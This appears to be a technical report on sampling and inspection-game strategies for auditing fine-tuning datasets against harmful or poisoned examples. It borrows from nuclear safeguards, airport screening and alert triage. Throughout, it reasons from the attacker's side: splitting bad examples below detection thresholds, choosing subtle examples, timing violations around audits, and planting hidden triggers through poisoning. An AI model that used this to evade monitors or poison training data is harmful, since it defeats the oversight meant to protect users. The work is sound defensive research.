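Nuclear inspectors use different instruments for different checks. The IAEA distinguishes three levels of falsification. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item. In a partial defect, some fraction remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

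Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, show how to combine instruments for the three levels. A reactor keeps its used fuel assemblies, which are bundles of thin fuel rods called pins, in a water-filled pond. Inspectors can't easily reach the assemblies once they go into dry casks, so the check beforehand has to be thorough. The times below are for an experienced inspector.

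| Instrument | Time per assembly | Smallest removal it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer for the light that used fuel gives off under water | 3 seconds | All pins |
| Digital camera for the same light | 1 minute | 30% of the pins |
| Gamma-ray scanner | 7 minutes, including placement | A single pin |

In one example, the pond holds 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg. A thief could get that much by emptying 4 assemblies, taking 28 pins from each of 14, or taking one pin from each of 384.

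The thief does best by taking slightly too few pins from each assembly for an instrument to detect. The camera can't detect the theft of 28 pins, and taking that many from each assembly leaves fewer falsified assemblies for the scanner to find. The inspectors therefore need 379 scans to find one of 14 falsified assemblies. A thief who takes 95 of the 96 pins avoids detection by the viewer and has to falsify only 5 assemblies. Finding one of those takes 922 measurements with the scanner or the camera, so the inspectors add 543 with the camera. A thief who takes all 96 pins has to empty only 4 assemblies. Finding one of those takes 1,094 measurements with any of the three instruments, so the inspectors add 172 with the viewer.

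This plan has at least a 90% chance of detecting the theft if the thief takes the same number of pins from each assembly, whatever that number is. It would take about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. A plan with a 50% chance of detection would take 17 hours.

In another example, with 2,000 assemblies and 4 kg of plutonium in each, the middle instrument, the camera, nearly halves the number of scans needed. Inspectors with the scanner and the camera need 560 scans. With only the scanner and the viewer, they need 1,072, because the scanner then has to catch every theft that leaves even one pin behind. If inspectors scan only 20 assemblies and check the other 1,980 with the viewer, the cheapest instrument, they have about a 3% chance of catching a thief who leaves one pin in each targeted assembly.

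*An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, extends the method to instruments whose errors vary continuously. Each more sensitive instrument gets a smaller sample. An instrument misses most defects smaller than its typical error, so the sample for the next instrument has to be large enough to catch them.

For a fine-tuning dataset, a quick scan by a filter or a skimming reader corresponds to the viewer and catches openly harmful examples. Close reading corresponds to the camera and catches examples that pass at a glance but have a clear purpose once someone thinks them through or decodes them. Tests of the trained model have to deal with the smallest defects, where each example contributes too little for any reader to object to.

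The last match is loose because a gamma-ray scanner measures one item at a time. A better parallel is a statistic that adds up the differences between declared and measured amounts over a whole group of items. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* considers adding this to the usual tests of single items because it is better at detecting bias defects. Shortages too small to detect in single items can be detected in the total, provided that they all go in the same direction. Training similarly combines the influence of thousands of examples in one set of weights, so a test of the model checks their combined effect.

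### A few large falsifications or many small ones

Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from ordinary quality control because defects in quality control happen by accident. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, had already warned that someone may make a violation harder to find by tampering with the items before the inspector draws a sample.

In the data verification model that Avenhaus and Canty describe, a party must report data on its stocks or emissions, and an inspector compares a random sample of the reports with independent observations. *Optimal Data Verification Tests* (Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski, 1991) describes the inspector's next decision, whether to accept the reports or conclude that the party has falsified them. This becomes a game when the party can choose how to spread a given total falsification across its reports,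 because the inspector's best sampling plan and the party's best way to spread the falsification depend on each other.

A fine-tuning provider has less to check against than a nuclear inspector does. A plant operator declares how much plutonium is in each assembly, and the inspector can compare that figure with a measurement. The closest equivalent in fine-tuning is the customer's stated purpose, which is little guide to what any single example should contain.

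Suppose an attacker can get the same harmful model by including either 10 blatant examples or 100 subtle ones in a dataset of 10,000. A quick scan takes 5 seconds per example and catches only blatant ones, while a close reading takes a minute per example and catches both kinds. The provider has four hours of a reader's time for the job. These figures are invented.

| Use of the four hours | Chance of catching 10 blatant examples | Chance of catching 100 subtle examples |
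|---|---|---|
| 2,880 quick scans | 97% | 0% |
| 240 close readings | 22% | 91% |
| 1,185 quick scans and 141 close readings | 76% | 76% |

An attacker who knows the plan will choose the column with the lower figure, so the mixed plan is the best of the three. It is also the best possible division of four hours, because any shift toward one kind of reading makes the other kind of attack safer for the attacker. ORIGAMI equalizes the attacker's gain across kinds of job for the same reason. To reach 95% against both attacks, the provider would need 295 close readings and 2,294 quick scans, which would take about 8 hours. Reading all 2,589 examples closely would take 43 hours.

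If the attacker can choose among more than two sizes of bad example, the best choice depends on how the chance of recognition rises with an example's harm. Let *s* be the amount each bad example contributes to the total harm the attacker needs, and let *w* be the chance that a reader recognizes an example of that size. Halving *s* doubles the number of examples needed, so it helps the attacker only if *w* falls by more than half. The attacker therefore looks for the size with the lowest *w*/*s*, and a provider that improves its readers should start with examples of that size.

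Attackers could also take different amounts from different items. IAEA plans usually assume that a thief takes the same amount from every falsified item, but Krieger and colleagues tested a mix. In their example, a thief took 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10, in a pond of 2,000 assemblies, for exactly 8 kg in total. A plan designed for a 50% chance of detection detected this theft about 91% of the time. They leave open whether equal amounts are always the worst case for the inspector.

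Spreading the theft over two groups of assemblies helped the thief slightly. Krieger and colleagues designed sampling plans that gave a 90% chance of detecting a theft within either group. When the thief took 2 kg from one group and 6 kg from the other, the chance fell to 88%, which a few extra measurements in each group corrected. A provider that divides a dataset into parts and samples each one should check its plan against an attacker who uses several parts at once.

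The 95% target is adjustable too. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) shows that in the basic inspection game, deterrence requires the chance of a miss, *β*, to be below *F*/(*G* + *F*), where *F* is the attacker's penalty if caught and *G* is the gain if missed. When the penalty is four times the gain, the limit is 80%, and reading 23 examples from every dataset is enough to deter an attacker who needs 100 bad examples. If the attacker would gain $1,000 and loses only a $120 fee, *β* has to be below about 11%, which takes about 221 examples. A provider with strong penalties can therefore read much less, unless it expects attackers who don't care about penalties.

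### The least amount worth diverting

All of these calculations require *r*, the number of bad examples the provider wants to be able to find. Nuclear inspectors derive their equivalent from the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for material lost in processing. Inspectors divide this quantity by the average amount in each item to get the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty.

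The fine-tuning equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium would be the smallest number of bad examples that produces a model useful to an attacker. A provider could estimate this number by training copies of a model on datasets with increasing numbers of bad examples and testing each copy. But the result would hold only for that base model and that kind of harm, whereas the plutonium threshold is the same in every country. The provider would have to repeat the work for each new model, and each trial costs as much as a fine-tuning job.

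It is unclear whether to measure the quantity of bad examples as a number or as a share of the dataset. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the same bad examples can do more harm when mixed with harmless ones, so a provider cannot assume that a dataset with a smaller share of bad examples is safer. The earlier studies it reviews suggest different answers. In one, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. In another, on people's ratings of answers, poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a trigger that worked on every prompt.

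If an attacker needs 5% of the examples, reading about 60 gives a 95% chance of detection at any dataset size. If 250 examples are enough, the same chance requires reading about 119 examples in a dataset of 10,000, but 119,000 in one of 10 million, the largest that Google Cloud accepts. Neither study measured ordinary customers' fine-tuning jobs, so these figures only show how much the required reading depends on which assumption is used. Planning for a fixed number is the more cautious choice for large datasets.

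Training examples also differ in how much they affect a model. Krieger, Burr and Norman (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, study a similar problem, in which nuclear items vary in mass and a thief empties as few of them as possible. The thief would pick the heaviest items, so a sample size based on the average mass would be too small. Similarly, an attacker who finds unusually potent examples needs fewer of them, and the provider may not know which ones are potent. A provider should therefore base *r* on the most effective examples it can find in its own trials rather than on typical ones.

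The IAEA also watches for protracted diversion, in which someone removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. If a service lets customers continue training a model they have already tuned, the provider should count bad examples across all the datasets used on that model. Suppose an attacker splits 100 bad examples evenly between two datasets of 10,000. If the provider reads 295 examples from each, it has about a 78% chance of finding a bad example in any one dataset, and the usual 95% chance of finding one in at least one of the two. Splitting doesn't help the attacker unless the provider skips one of the datasets or judges each job separately.

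### When to sample and when to read everything

Sampling saves money only when each reading is expensive. At a minute per example and $60 an hour, a person costs $1 per example, so reading 295 examples costs $295 and reading all 10,000 costs $10,000. If the examples average 1,000 tokens and a language model reads a million tokens for $1, the model can read the whole dataset for $10. (The prices are invented.)

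A model can be worth using even if it misses most bad examples, because the chance of catching any one of them is the recognition rate multiplied by the share of the dataset read. With 10 bad examples in 10,000, a model that reads everything but recognizes only a fifth of the bad examples has an 89% chance of catching at least one, compared with 26% for a person who recognizes all of them but reads only 295 examples.

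An auditing agent that opens individual examples is also sampling the dataset, even if it runs on a cheap model. If it reads 50 random examples from a dataset in which 1% are bad, it has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one bad example. An agent that chooses its examples well may do better. The whole-dataset summaries in the study by Egler and colleagues avoid sampling, though a summary may leave out the few bad examples.

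A model that reads every example will also produce many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of good examples, it will flag about 100 in an honest dataset of 10,000, and a person can check those in under two hours. Checking flagged examples is a better use of the person's time than reading 100 random ones, as long as the model can recognize the kind of bad examples in the dataset.

Some human reading should still be random, because an adaptive attacker will look for examples that the model never flags. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged examples and finds nothing wrong, the provider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged examples are recognizably bad to a person. A dataset of 10,000 could still contain nearly 100 such examples. A provider that pools the random readings from many jobs can estimate much more accurately how often its model misses bad examples,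 although the average may not reveal a single customer who has found a kind the model consistently misses.

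## Choosing which jobs get which check

After a provider decides how many jobs to audit and how much of each dataset to read, it usually has several checks to choose from. Attackers who learn which check it uses can design their jobs to pass it. The provider can respond by choosing checks at random, just as it randomly chooses which jobs to audit.

### Mixing checks with different blind spots

Suppose a provider can run only one check per job and has two to choose from. Attackers have two ways of hiding a harmful job. The detection rates are invented.

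| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 80% | 10% |
| Check 2 | 20% | 70% |

If the provider always runs check 1, attackers who find out will use attack B, and the check will catch 10% of them. If the provider always runs check 2, they will use attack A, and the check will catch 20%. So if the provider always runs the same check, the best catch rate it can guarantee is 20%.

Suppose the provider picks one check at random for each job, choosing check 1 with probability *y*. It then detects attack A with probability 0.2 + 0.6*y* and attack B with probability 0.7 − 0.6*y*. Both probabilities are 45% when *y* is 5/12, or about 42%. This more than doubles the guaranteed detection rate, and the provider still runs only one check per job. As with the audit rate, the provider can announce the 42% figure without helping attackers.

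Running both checks on half the jobs would cost the same, but it would guarantee a detection rate of only 36.5%, even if the two checks made their mistakes independently. Some harmful jobs would fail both checks, and the second failure adds nothing. A provider on a limited budget should therefore spread its checks over different jobs before running both on the same job.

Mixing two checks can't detect an attack more often than the better check would alone, because the mixture's detection rate is an average of the two checks' rates. If a third attack always gets past both checks, it also gets past every mixture of them, and attackers who know about it will use nothing else. The provider then needs a new check. Mixing is also pointless if one check is better against every attack and costs no more.

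Real checks miss different attacks. TRACE, for example, is weak at detecting the hidden triggers that the weight-based monitor usually catches. Egler and colleagues found that their agent needed summaries of the whole dataset to catch a job with a few harmful examples among many harmless ones.

### How different the checks have to be

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) studied a defender with two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into good and bad. An attacker watches the classifiers' decisions and tries to infer the rule. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if the defender can learn a classifier efficiently from examples, an attacker with enough observations can efficiently learn to copy it.

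If the defender switches between two classifiers at random, the attacker's copy is less accurate. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and let *p* be the probability that the defender uses the first. The attacker's best copy is wrong on Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of the inputs. If the classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs and the defender uses each half the time, the best copy is wrong on 10%.

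The price of switching is that the defender sometimes uses its less accurate classifier. Vorobeychik and Li give the attacker's errors a weight *β* and the defender's own errors a weight 1 − *β*. If the error rates are *ε*₁ for the worse classifier and *ε*₂ for the better one, the defender should use each half the time when

*β*Δ > (1 − *β*)(*ε*₁ − *ε*₂),

and only the better one when the inequality is reversed. Nothing in between is ever strictly best. As *p* rises from zero to one half, the attacker's errors and the defender's errors both grow at a constant rate, so if the first step is worthwhile, so are all the others. Vorobeychik and Li found this surprising, because one might expect the defender to shift gradually toward the better classifier as its advantage grows.

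The inequality also favors mixing because two classifiers can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they disagree, so Δ is at least *ε*₁ − *ε*₂. Using the more accurate classifier alone can be the better choice only if the defender cares more about its own errors than about the attacker's errors.

Vorobeychik and Li added explicit attacks to the model and found that an even mix was best against highly targeted attacks, while no mixing was typically best against indiscriminate ones. A customer who wants one particular harmful job approved seems closer to the first case. In the table above, an even mix would guarantee 40% detection, compared with 45% for the best mix, so a provider in that example that doesn't know its detection rates for each attack would lose little by splitting its checks evenly.

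They also tested mixing on spam filters trained on emails from the energy company Enron. They split the email features into two sets, trained one filter on each, and switched between the filters at random. This made the filters harder to copy, but the benefit shrank as the training data grew, because the two filters became more alike. For the same reason, two auditing agents that use the same language model and similar instructions will probably miss many of the same jobs. An agent that reads the dataset and a program that compares weights would make a better pair.

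A provider with only one check can still vary its threshold. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, 2014) found that choosing randomly among several thresholds forces attackers to use less effective attacks and substantially lowers the defender's expected loss. For example, an attacker who knows that an agent flags every score of 9 or more can aim for 8. If the threshold is sometimes 6, that attacker must either risk being flagged or use a weaker attack.

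### Giving each kind of job its own mix

So far, this report has assumed that every job faces the same mix of checks. Airports must also choose who gets which check, and their problem is larger because they have several kinds of screening machine and passengers who differ in risk. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016), which came out of work with the US Transportation Security Administration, models this problem as a threat screening game.

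In their model, each passenger belongs to a category, such as high-risk passengers on a certain flight. The screener assigns a team of machines to each passenger, partly at random. The attacker sees the probabilities, then chooses which category to pose as, when to arrive and what weapon to carry. Some attackers can't choose their category freely, because the authorities assign the risk level.

If a team screens a share *s* of a category's passengers and detects a given weapon with probability *e*, it contributes *s* × *e* to the detection rate. The total rate for that category and weapon is the sum of all the teams' contributions. The two-check table is the smallest case, with one category, two weapons and two teams of one machine each. A linear program chooses the shares that leave the screener best off when the attacker responds with their best option.

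Honest passengers use up the machines' capacity, just as honest jobs use up a provider's audits. In one example, nine passengers arrive and each of two machines can handle six. Every passenger must pass through at least one machine, so only three can pass through both.

The linear program may also assign an average of 2.8 passengers to a team, but each hour's schedule can only assign whole passengers. The screener needs a lottery over whole-number schedules that produces the right averages, and sometimes no such lottery exists. Finding the best plan that a lottery can carry out is NP-hard. Brown and colleagues developed a method that starts from the ideal averages and splits machines' capacities into smaller limits until a lottery is possible. In randomly generated games, the screener did as well with this method as with the ideal averages. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview of this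 field, describes later versions that allow for uncertain arrivals and different screening speeds.

Brown and colleagues also found that plans that distinguished passengers by both risk level and flight did better, for every number of flights tested, than plans that used only risk level or treated everyone alike. In one example with five flights, the cruder plans protected one flight adequately and left another exposed. A provider could similarly gain from sorting jobs by base model and account history, for example by giving jobs on its strongest model two checks and most other jobs one.

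### Which alarms people should look at

Checks produce alarms, and someone has to decide which alarms to investigate. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates this decision from prediction. It uses one step to learn what attackers prefer and another to choose what to inspect, partly at random and within operational limits.

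Security teams often inspect the most serious alarms first. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues) points out that an attacker who learns this rule can evade detection indefinitely by attacking only less valuable targets. The paper's model is based on a US Air Force unit that receives millions of alerts a day. Software dismisses most of them, but thousands remain for a limited number of analysts, who differ in speed and expertise.

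The model sets the probability that each analyst investigates each kind of alert. The main difficulty is again that an analyst can only finish a whole number of alerts. If an alert takes 0.4 of a shift, an analyst can finish two per shift, not two and a half. The exact problem is NP-hard, but a shortcut, which keeps close to the ideal averages, was up to 100 times faster and lost less than 1% in quality.

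Schlenker and colleagues compared their plan with two simpler ones on random games with 20 computer systems, five attack methods and ten analysts. The defender lost between 1 and 10 for an undetected attack and nothing for a detected one. With four types of alert, the average loss was 7.52 under their plan, 9.09 when analysts took the most serious alerts first, and 9.65 when analysts chose alerts at random.

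Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, found that investigating alerts in order of severity was much worse than that. They studied audits at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open patients' records about 1.8 million times each workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts, for example by opening a neighbor's file.

Their auditor sets a fixed spending limit for each type of alert, then works through the types in random order until the budget runs out. The limits keep one common type from using up the whole budget. Because the order is random, attackers can't know which types will come last. The auditor can follow this plan without knowing how many alerts will arrive.

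In a small invented example, the auditor can do two audits a day, with at most one for each of four types, so the first two types in the order get one audit each. The best plan chooses at random among four orders, with probabilities of 36%, 38%, 12% and 14%. The type most valuable to attackers gets an audit on about 64% of days, and the least valuable on 38%.

Yan and colleagues found that this plan beat three alternatives on the hospital's data, which had seven types of alert. Checking the most damaging types first tended to do very badly, because attackers could predict it. In the model, attackers gained 27 from the most valuable type and 24 or 25 from the next three, so they lost little by switching away from the top type. A fixed order does less harm when the top target is worth far more than the rest, as in the earlier example with software and finance jobs.

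Yan and colleagues' plan deterred every attacker in the model when the budget was large enough to audit 90 of the roughly 420 alerts expected each day. Real attackers might be harder to deter, because the researchers chose the gains and penalties themselves and assumed that attackers are fully rational, strike once and gain exactly what the auditor loses.

### Customers who declare a purpose

If a provider relaxes its filters for customers who declare certain purposes, such as moderating comments or testing computer security, attackers will declare those purposes too.

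Das and colleagues studied this kind of lie. In their model, a person of one type can claim to be another to get a larger payment. The auditor sets an audit probability for each claim *k*, which pays pay(*k*) if the auditor believes it and costs a liar pen(*k*) if an audit exposes it. To hold the value of a lie to *u*, the auditor sets

*p*ₖ = (pay(*k*) − *u*) / pen(*k*).

The auditor applies this to the lies it is prepared to leave most attractive, so that they are all worth the same, and audits other tempting claims slightly more to make them worth less. Claims already worth less than *u* need no audits. This is the ORIGAMI formula again, with a detection rate of 1 and the total loss from being caught written as pen(*k*). The audit only has to show that a claim is false, not discover the truth, so a fine-tuning auditor could just check whether the dataset fits the purpose the customer gave.

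For example, suppose an attacker's job is worth 8 if the provider believes it is for security testing, 5 if it believes it is for moderation, and 2 if it treats the job as ordinary business. An attacker who is caught loses that value and a further 6. The numbers are invented. To hold every lie to 2, the provider needs these audit rates:

| Declared purpose | Gain if believed | Loss if caught | Rate if audits never miss | Rate at 56.2% detection |
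|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | 8 | 14 | 43% | 76% |
| Moderation | 5 | 11 | 27% | 49% |
| Ordinary business | 2 | 8 | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the rates divided by the detection rate. This extends the work of Das and colleagues, who assume that audits never miss and leave unreliable audits for future work.

They prove that people tell the truth if their honest claim is worth more than *u*, and tell one of the most profitable lies if it is worth less, because the value of a lie doesn't depend on who tells it. In the example, a real moderation company gets 5 by telling the truth, so it has no reason to lie. An attacker whose true purpose would be worth nothing still lies, because any of the three claims is worth 2. To reduce that value to 1, the provider would also have to audit about 22% of ordinary jobs, which are probably most of its business.

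The threshold also helps explain why, in this model, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting its rates to the mix of claims. People respond to the audit rates they end up facing, so some fixed set of rates can produce any outcome that adjustable rates can. The result requires that penalties grow no faster, proportionally, than payments. It may not hold if one customer can shift the mix by submitting thousands of jobs.

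A fixed number of audits is riskier than a fixed rate. In the two-type example from the discussion of deterrence, claimants do better by being honest if the auditor checks more than 25% of high claims. Suppose there are 1,000 claimants, half of them entitled to the high payment, and 200 audits. If everyone is honest, the auditor checks 40% of the 500 high claims, so honesty is the better choice. If everyone claims the high payment, the auditor can check only 20% of claims, so lying is the better choice for those not entitled to it. Either situation can sustain itself. Das and colleagues prove that no plan with 250 audits or fewer can rule out the situation in which everyone claims the high payment. A provider should therefore keep some audits in reserve for months when many customers declare a sensitive purpose.

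The list of purposes to choose from doesn't need to be long. When Das and colleagues divided the same population into 2 to 200 types, the auditor's results improved quickly as the number of types increased, then leveled off.

### When every job gets an audit

Suppose 100 of a month's 100,000 jobs are harmful. If the provider audits every job at the 56.2% detection rate and 1% false positive rate that Egler and colleagues measured, it will flag about 56 harmful jobs and 999 honest ones. If it blocked every flagged job, it would refuse about 18 honest jobs for each harmful one.

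Even the figure of 56 may be optimistic, because the measured rate is an average over eight attacks, and attackers who know which one the agent misses most often will use it.

The audits themselves are affordable for many services. Basic audits, at $1 each, would cost $100,000 for the month. Audits with all tools, at an assumed $3 each, would take 2.5% of revenue if jobs brought in $120 on average, as in the study. Very small jobs bring in less than $3, but the provider could set a minimum charge.

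Reviewers are harder to find. At half an hour per flag, 1,055 flags would take about three people working full time. Half an hour may be enough to dismiss an obviously mistaken flag, but refusing a paying customer calls for more care. At four hours per flag, the provider would need 26 people who can judge chemistry, computer code and encoded text, and whom customers would trust with private data. A provider can buy another 10,000 audits in a day, but it can't hire and train 26 such people that quickly. Once audits are cheap, the provider has to limit its checks to what reviewers have time for and honest customers will tolerate.

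Auditing every job doesn't relieve this shortage by itself. Suppose reviewers can handle only half of the flags. If the provider audits every job and reviews a random half of the flags, it catches 28 harmful jobs. It would catch just as many by auditing half the jobs and reviewing every flag. The extra audits are useful only if they help the provider choose which flags to review.

One way to choose which jobs people review is to run a longer automated audit on every flagged job first. Suppose this second audit clears three quarters of the honest jobs and mistakenly clears a fifth of the harmful ones (both rates are invented). About 250 honest and 45 harmful jobs would remain, so reviewers would have 295 cases instead of 1,055. Without the second audit, 295 reviews would cover only 28% of the flagged jobs and catch 16 harmful ones, compared with 45.

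### A complete policy

A provider can combine these steps, as in this example with invented figures. Half of the provider's 100,000 monthly jobs use closed models and half use models with public weights. All 100 harmful jobs are on closed models, since attackers can retrain the public ones elsewhere. A cheap filter has already screened every job. The two main checks, from the first table of this section, cost $3 each and have a false positive rate of 1%. The second audit costs $30, and a four-hour human review costs $240. Reviewers recognize every harmful job but wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones they see.

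The provider audits every closed-model job. It also audits a random 5% of the others, to have some chance of noticing if attackers want those too. For each audited job, it randomly picks check 1 with 42% probability and check 2 otherwise.

| Step | Jobs | Monthly cost | Harmful jobs flagged or refused | Honest jobs flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1 or check 2, at random | 52,500 | $157,500 | 45 | 524 |
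| Second audit of each flag | 569 | $17,100 | 36 | 131 |
| Human review | 167 | $40,100 | 36 | 7 |

The policy costs about $215,000 a month and catches 36 of the 100 harmful jobs. It needs about four full-time reviewers and wrongly refuses about seven honest customers.

The next table compares the full policy with two simpler policies that use the same number of first checks. Auditing at random draws the 52,500 jobs evenly from all 100,000 and keeps the 42% mix of checks. The fixed rule audits the same jobs as the full policy but always uses check 2. Before attackers learn the policy, they use attacks A and B equally often.

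| Policy | Monthly cost | Caught before attackers learn it | Caught afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | $215,000 | 36 | 36 |
| Auditing at random | $210,000 | 19 | 19 |
| Fixed rule | $209,000 | 36 | 16 |

Random auditing is hard to predict, but nearly half its audits go to jobs that attackers don't want. The fixed rule works as well as the full policy until attackers discover it and all switch to attack A. No version of the policy would catch an attack that gets past both checks.

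Catching a harmful job costs the provider about $6,000, so the full policy is worth its cost if a missed harmful job does more damage than that. The policy would also deter attackers whose penalty is at least 1.8 times their gain. If only 10 of the 100,000 jobs were harmful, catching each one would cost about $57,000, and the provider would need to expect much worse damage, or a strong deterrent effect, to justify the expense.

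The result is also sensitive to the false positive rate. At 5% instead of 1%, the cost would rise to about $403,000 a month, and the provider would need 17 reviewers instead of four. To soften the effect of a long queue, the provider could borrow an idea from Yan and colleagues and have reviewers take the types of flag in a random order, with a limit on each type. Attackers then could not count on any type going unreviewed.

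## When to inspect: timing and surprise

The policy in the previous section audits each job once, around the time of training. But many customers submit jobs all year, and a provider that hosts the finished models can examine them again later. A provider that can do only a few audits per customer has to decide when to do them, and the customer may be watching for them.

### Dresher's game

Dresher studied when to inspect in 1962, for treaties that limit weapons production or ban nuclear tests. His game has *n* periods, and the inspector can inspect in *m* of them. The other player sees each inspection as it happens and may break the rules once, in any period. An inspection catches a violation only if both happen in the same period. The second player gets 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one, and 0 for obeying throughout. The inspector gets the opposite. Ferguson and Melolidakis,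 in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the players as a customs inspector and a smuggler. For a fine-tuning service, the periods could be one customer's monthly jobs.

Let *V*(*n*, *m*) be the violator's average gain when both sides play well. With no inspections left, *V*(*n*, 0) = 1. With an inspection for every period, the violator obeys and *V* = 0. Between these extremes, each period is a small game with these payoffs to the violator:

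| | Violate now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | *V*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) |
| Don't inspect | 1 | *V*(*n* − 1, *m*) |

Waiting leads to a shorter game of the same kind, so the values can be worked out from the shortest game upward.

Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods. Waiting until the second period is worth 1 to a violator if the inspector has already used the inspection, and 0 if the inspector has saved it. Violating at once gains 1 if there is no inspection and loses 1 if there is. So if the inspector inspects in the first period with probability *p*, waiting is worth *p* and violating at once is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1/3, and the violator then gains 1/3 either way. Any other *p* would make one option worth more than 1/3.

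Dresher's general formula is

*V*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)].

For *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, this is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, as before. Violating immediately is always worth 1 − 2*p*, so the chance of inspecting in the first period is (1 − *V*)/2. The next table applies this to a year of monthly jobs.

| Inspections in 12 months | Violator's average gain | Chance of inspecting in the first month |
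|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 41% |

With four inspections to use over 12 months, the inspector starts with a 29% chance of inspecting in the first month, below the 33% that an even spread would give. The inspector holds back because an inspection stops deterring attackers once they have seen it. With a single inspection, the best plan gives each of the first 11 months a 1/13 chance and the last month a 2/13 chance.

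### Audits that attackers can count

Von Stengel's *Recursive inspection games* lets the violator act several times, with a different reward each time. For example, a thief might steal nuclear material in stages and gain most from the last theft, which completes a bomb. The inspector's best plan doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspector does no worse without knowing that number. This result requires the penalty to be proportional to the reward at stake. An account ban is the same penalty whatever the job was worth to the attacker, so a provider can't rely on the result when an attacker's jobs differ in value.

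The paper also allows penalties larger than the gain. If the penalty is four times the gain, three inspections in 12 months still leave the violator an average profit of 22% of the gain. No penalty can reduce this profit to zero when there are fewer inspections than periods, because the violator can wait until the inspector has used them all. Committing to a random schedule only delays the violation until then.

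A provider can avoid this by fixing the audit rate instead of the number of audits. With the same penalty and an audit that never misses, a 20% chance of auditing each month's job is enough to deter the customer, as in the basic inspection game. That averages 2.4 audits a year, fewer than three, but the customer never reaches a month without the risk of an audit. Von Stengel similarly suggests that treaties could specify an overall frequency of inspections.

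Hiding the audits also works. If the provider picks three of the 12 months at random and the customer can't tell which, every month has a 25% chance of being audited, and an attacker loses, on average, a quarter of the gain from a violation. To keep audits hidden, a provider would have to release audited and unaudited models after the same delay. Otherwise a customer whose model arrives a day late can guess that it was audited.

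But holding inspections back is not always right. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a company that can dump one truckload of toxic waste in a river each day or pay to dispose of it legally. If caught, the company pays a fine and the game continues. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect each day with a probability equal to the cost of legal disposal divided by the fine, however many inspections remain. If legal disposal costs half the fine, an inspector with one inspection for 20 days has a 50% chance of using it on the first day. An attacker who can return with a new account after every ban is in a similar position, since each job is a separate gamble.

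### When harm grows until someone notices

In Dresher's game, an inspector who is absent during the violation can never find it. But a harmful model stays on the provider's servers, where a later audit can still detect it. The provider wants to detect it early because the harm grows with every day of use.

*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) studies an inspector who has a fixed number of hidden inspections and whose loss grows with the delay before detection. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) covers the case of one interim inspection during the year and a final inspection at year's end that always finds any violation.

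Suppose the inspector can come only at the end of month 4 or month 8. If the date is predictable, the violator can go undetected for eight months by starting right after a month 4 inspection or in January before a month 8 inspection. If the inspector chooses the date by coin toss, both starting dates give an average of six months. With three possible dates, at the ends of the first three quarters, the average falls to 5.5 months. If the inspector can come at any moment, it falls to 4.4 months, although there is still only one interim inspection.

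The 4.4 months comes from making the violator indifferent about when to start. Let *t* be the share of the year that has passed. By waiting one more moment, the violator loses that moment of illegal activity. But if the inspection happens in that moment, a violator who waited has the rest of the year, 1 − *t*, free of inspections. The two effects balance if the inspection's chance per unit of time is 1/(1 − *t*). Added up from the start of the year, these chances reach 100% when *t* = 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63% of the year. The inspector therefore never comes after about mid-August, when the final inspection is so close that an earlier one would be of little use. A violator who starts then has 37% of the year left, or 4.4 months, and every earlier start also gives 4.4 months on average.

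*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) adds missed detections and false alarms. At the 56.2% detection rate that Egler and colleagues measured for their auditing agent, its formulas give an average delay of 6.8 months. A false alarm rate of 1% hardly changes this delay. But in the model, a violator learns from a false alarm that the only interim inspection is over, and one who has not yet started violating then starts at once. A provider that clears a customer after a mistaken flag should therefore keep some chance of auditing that customer again soon.

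Secrecy changes the best inspection plan. Avenhaus compares hidden inspections with visible ones, taking the visible case from *Playing for time* (2005), by Avenhaus and Canty. A violator who can see the inspection can start in January or wait and start right after it. If the inspection never misses, a violation started in January lasts until the inspection, and one started after it lasts until the end of the year. Both expected durations depend only on the average inspection date, so choosing the date at random does not help, and the inspector should inspect in the middle of the year.

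| One interim inspection | Average delay, perfect detection | Average delay, 56.2% detection |
|---|---|---|
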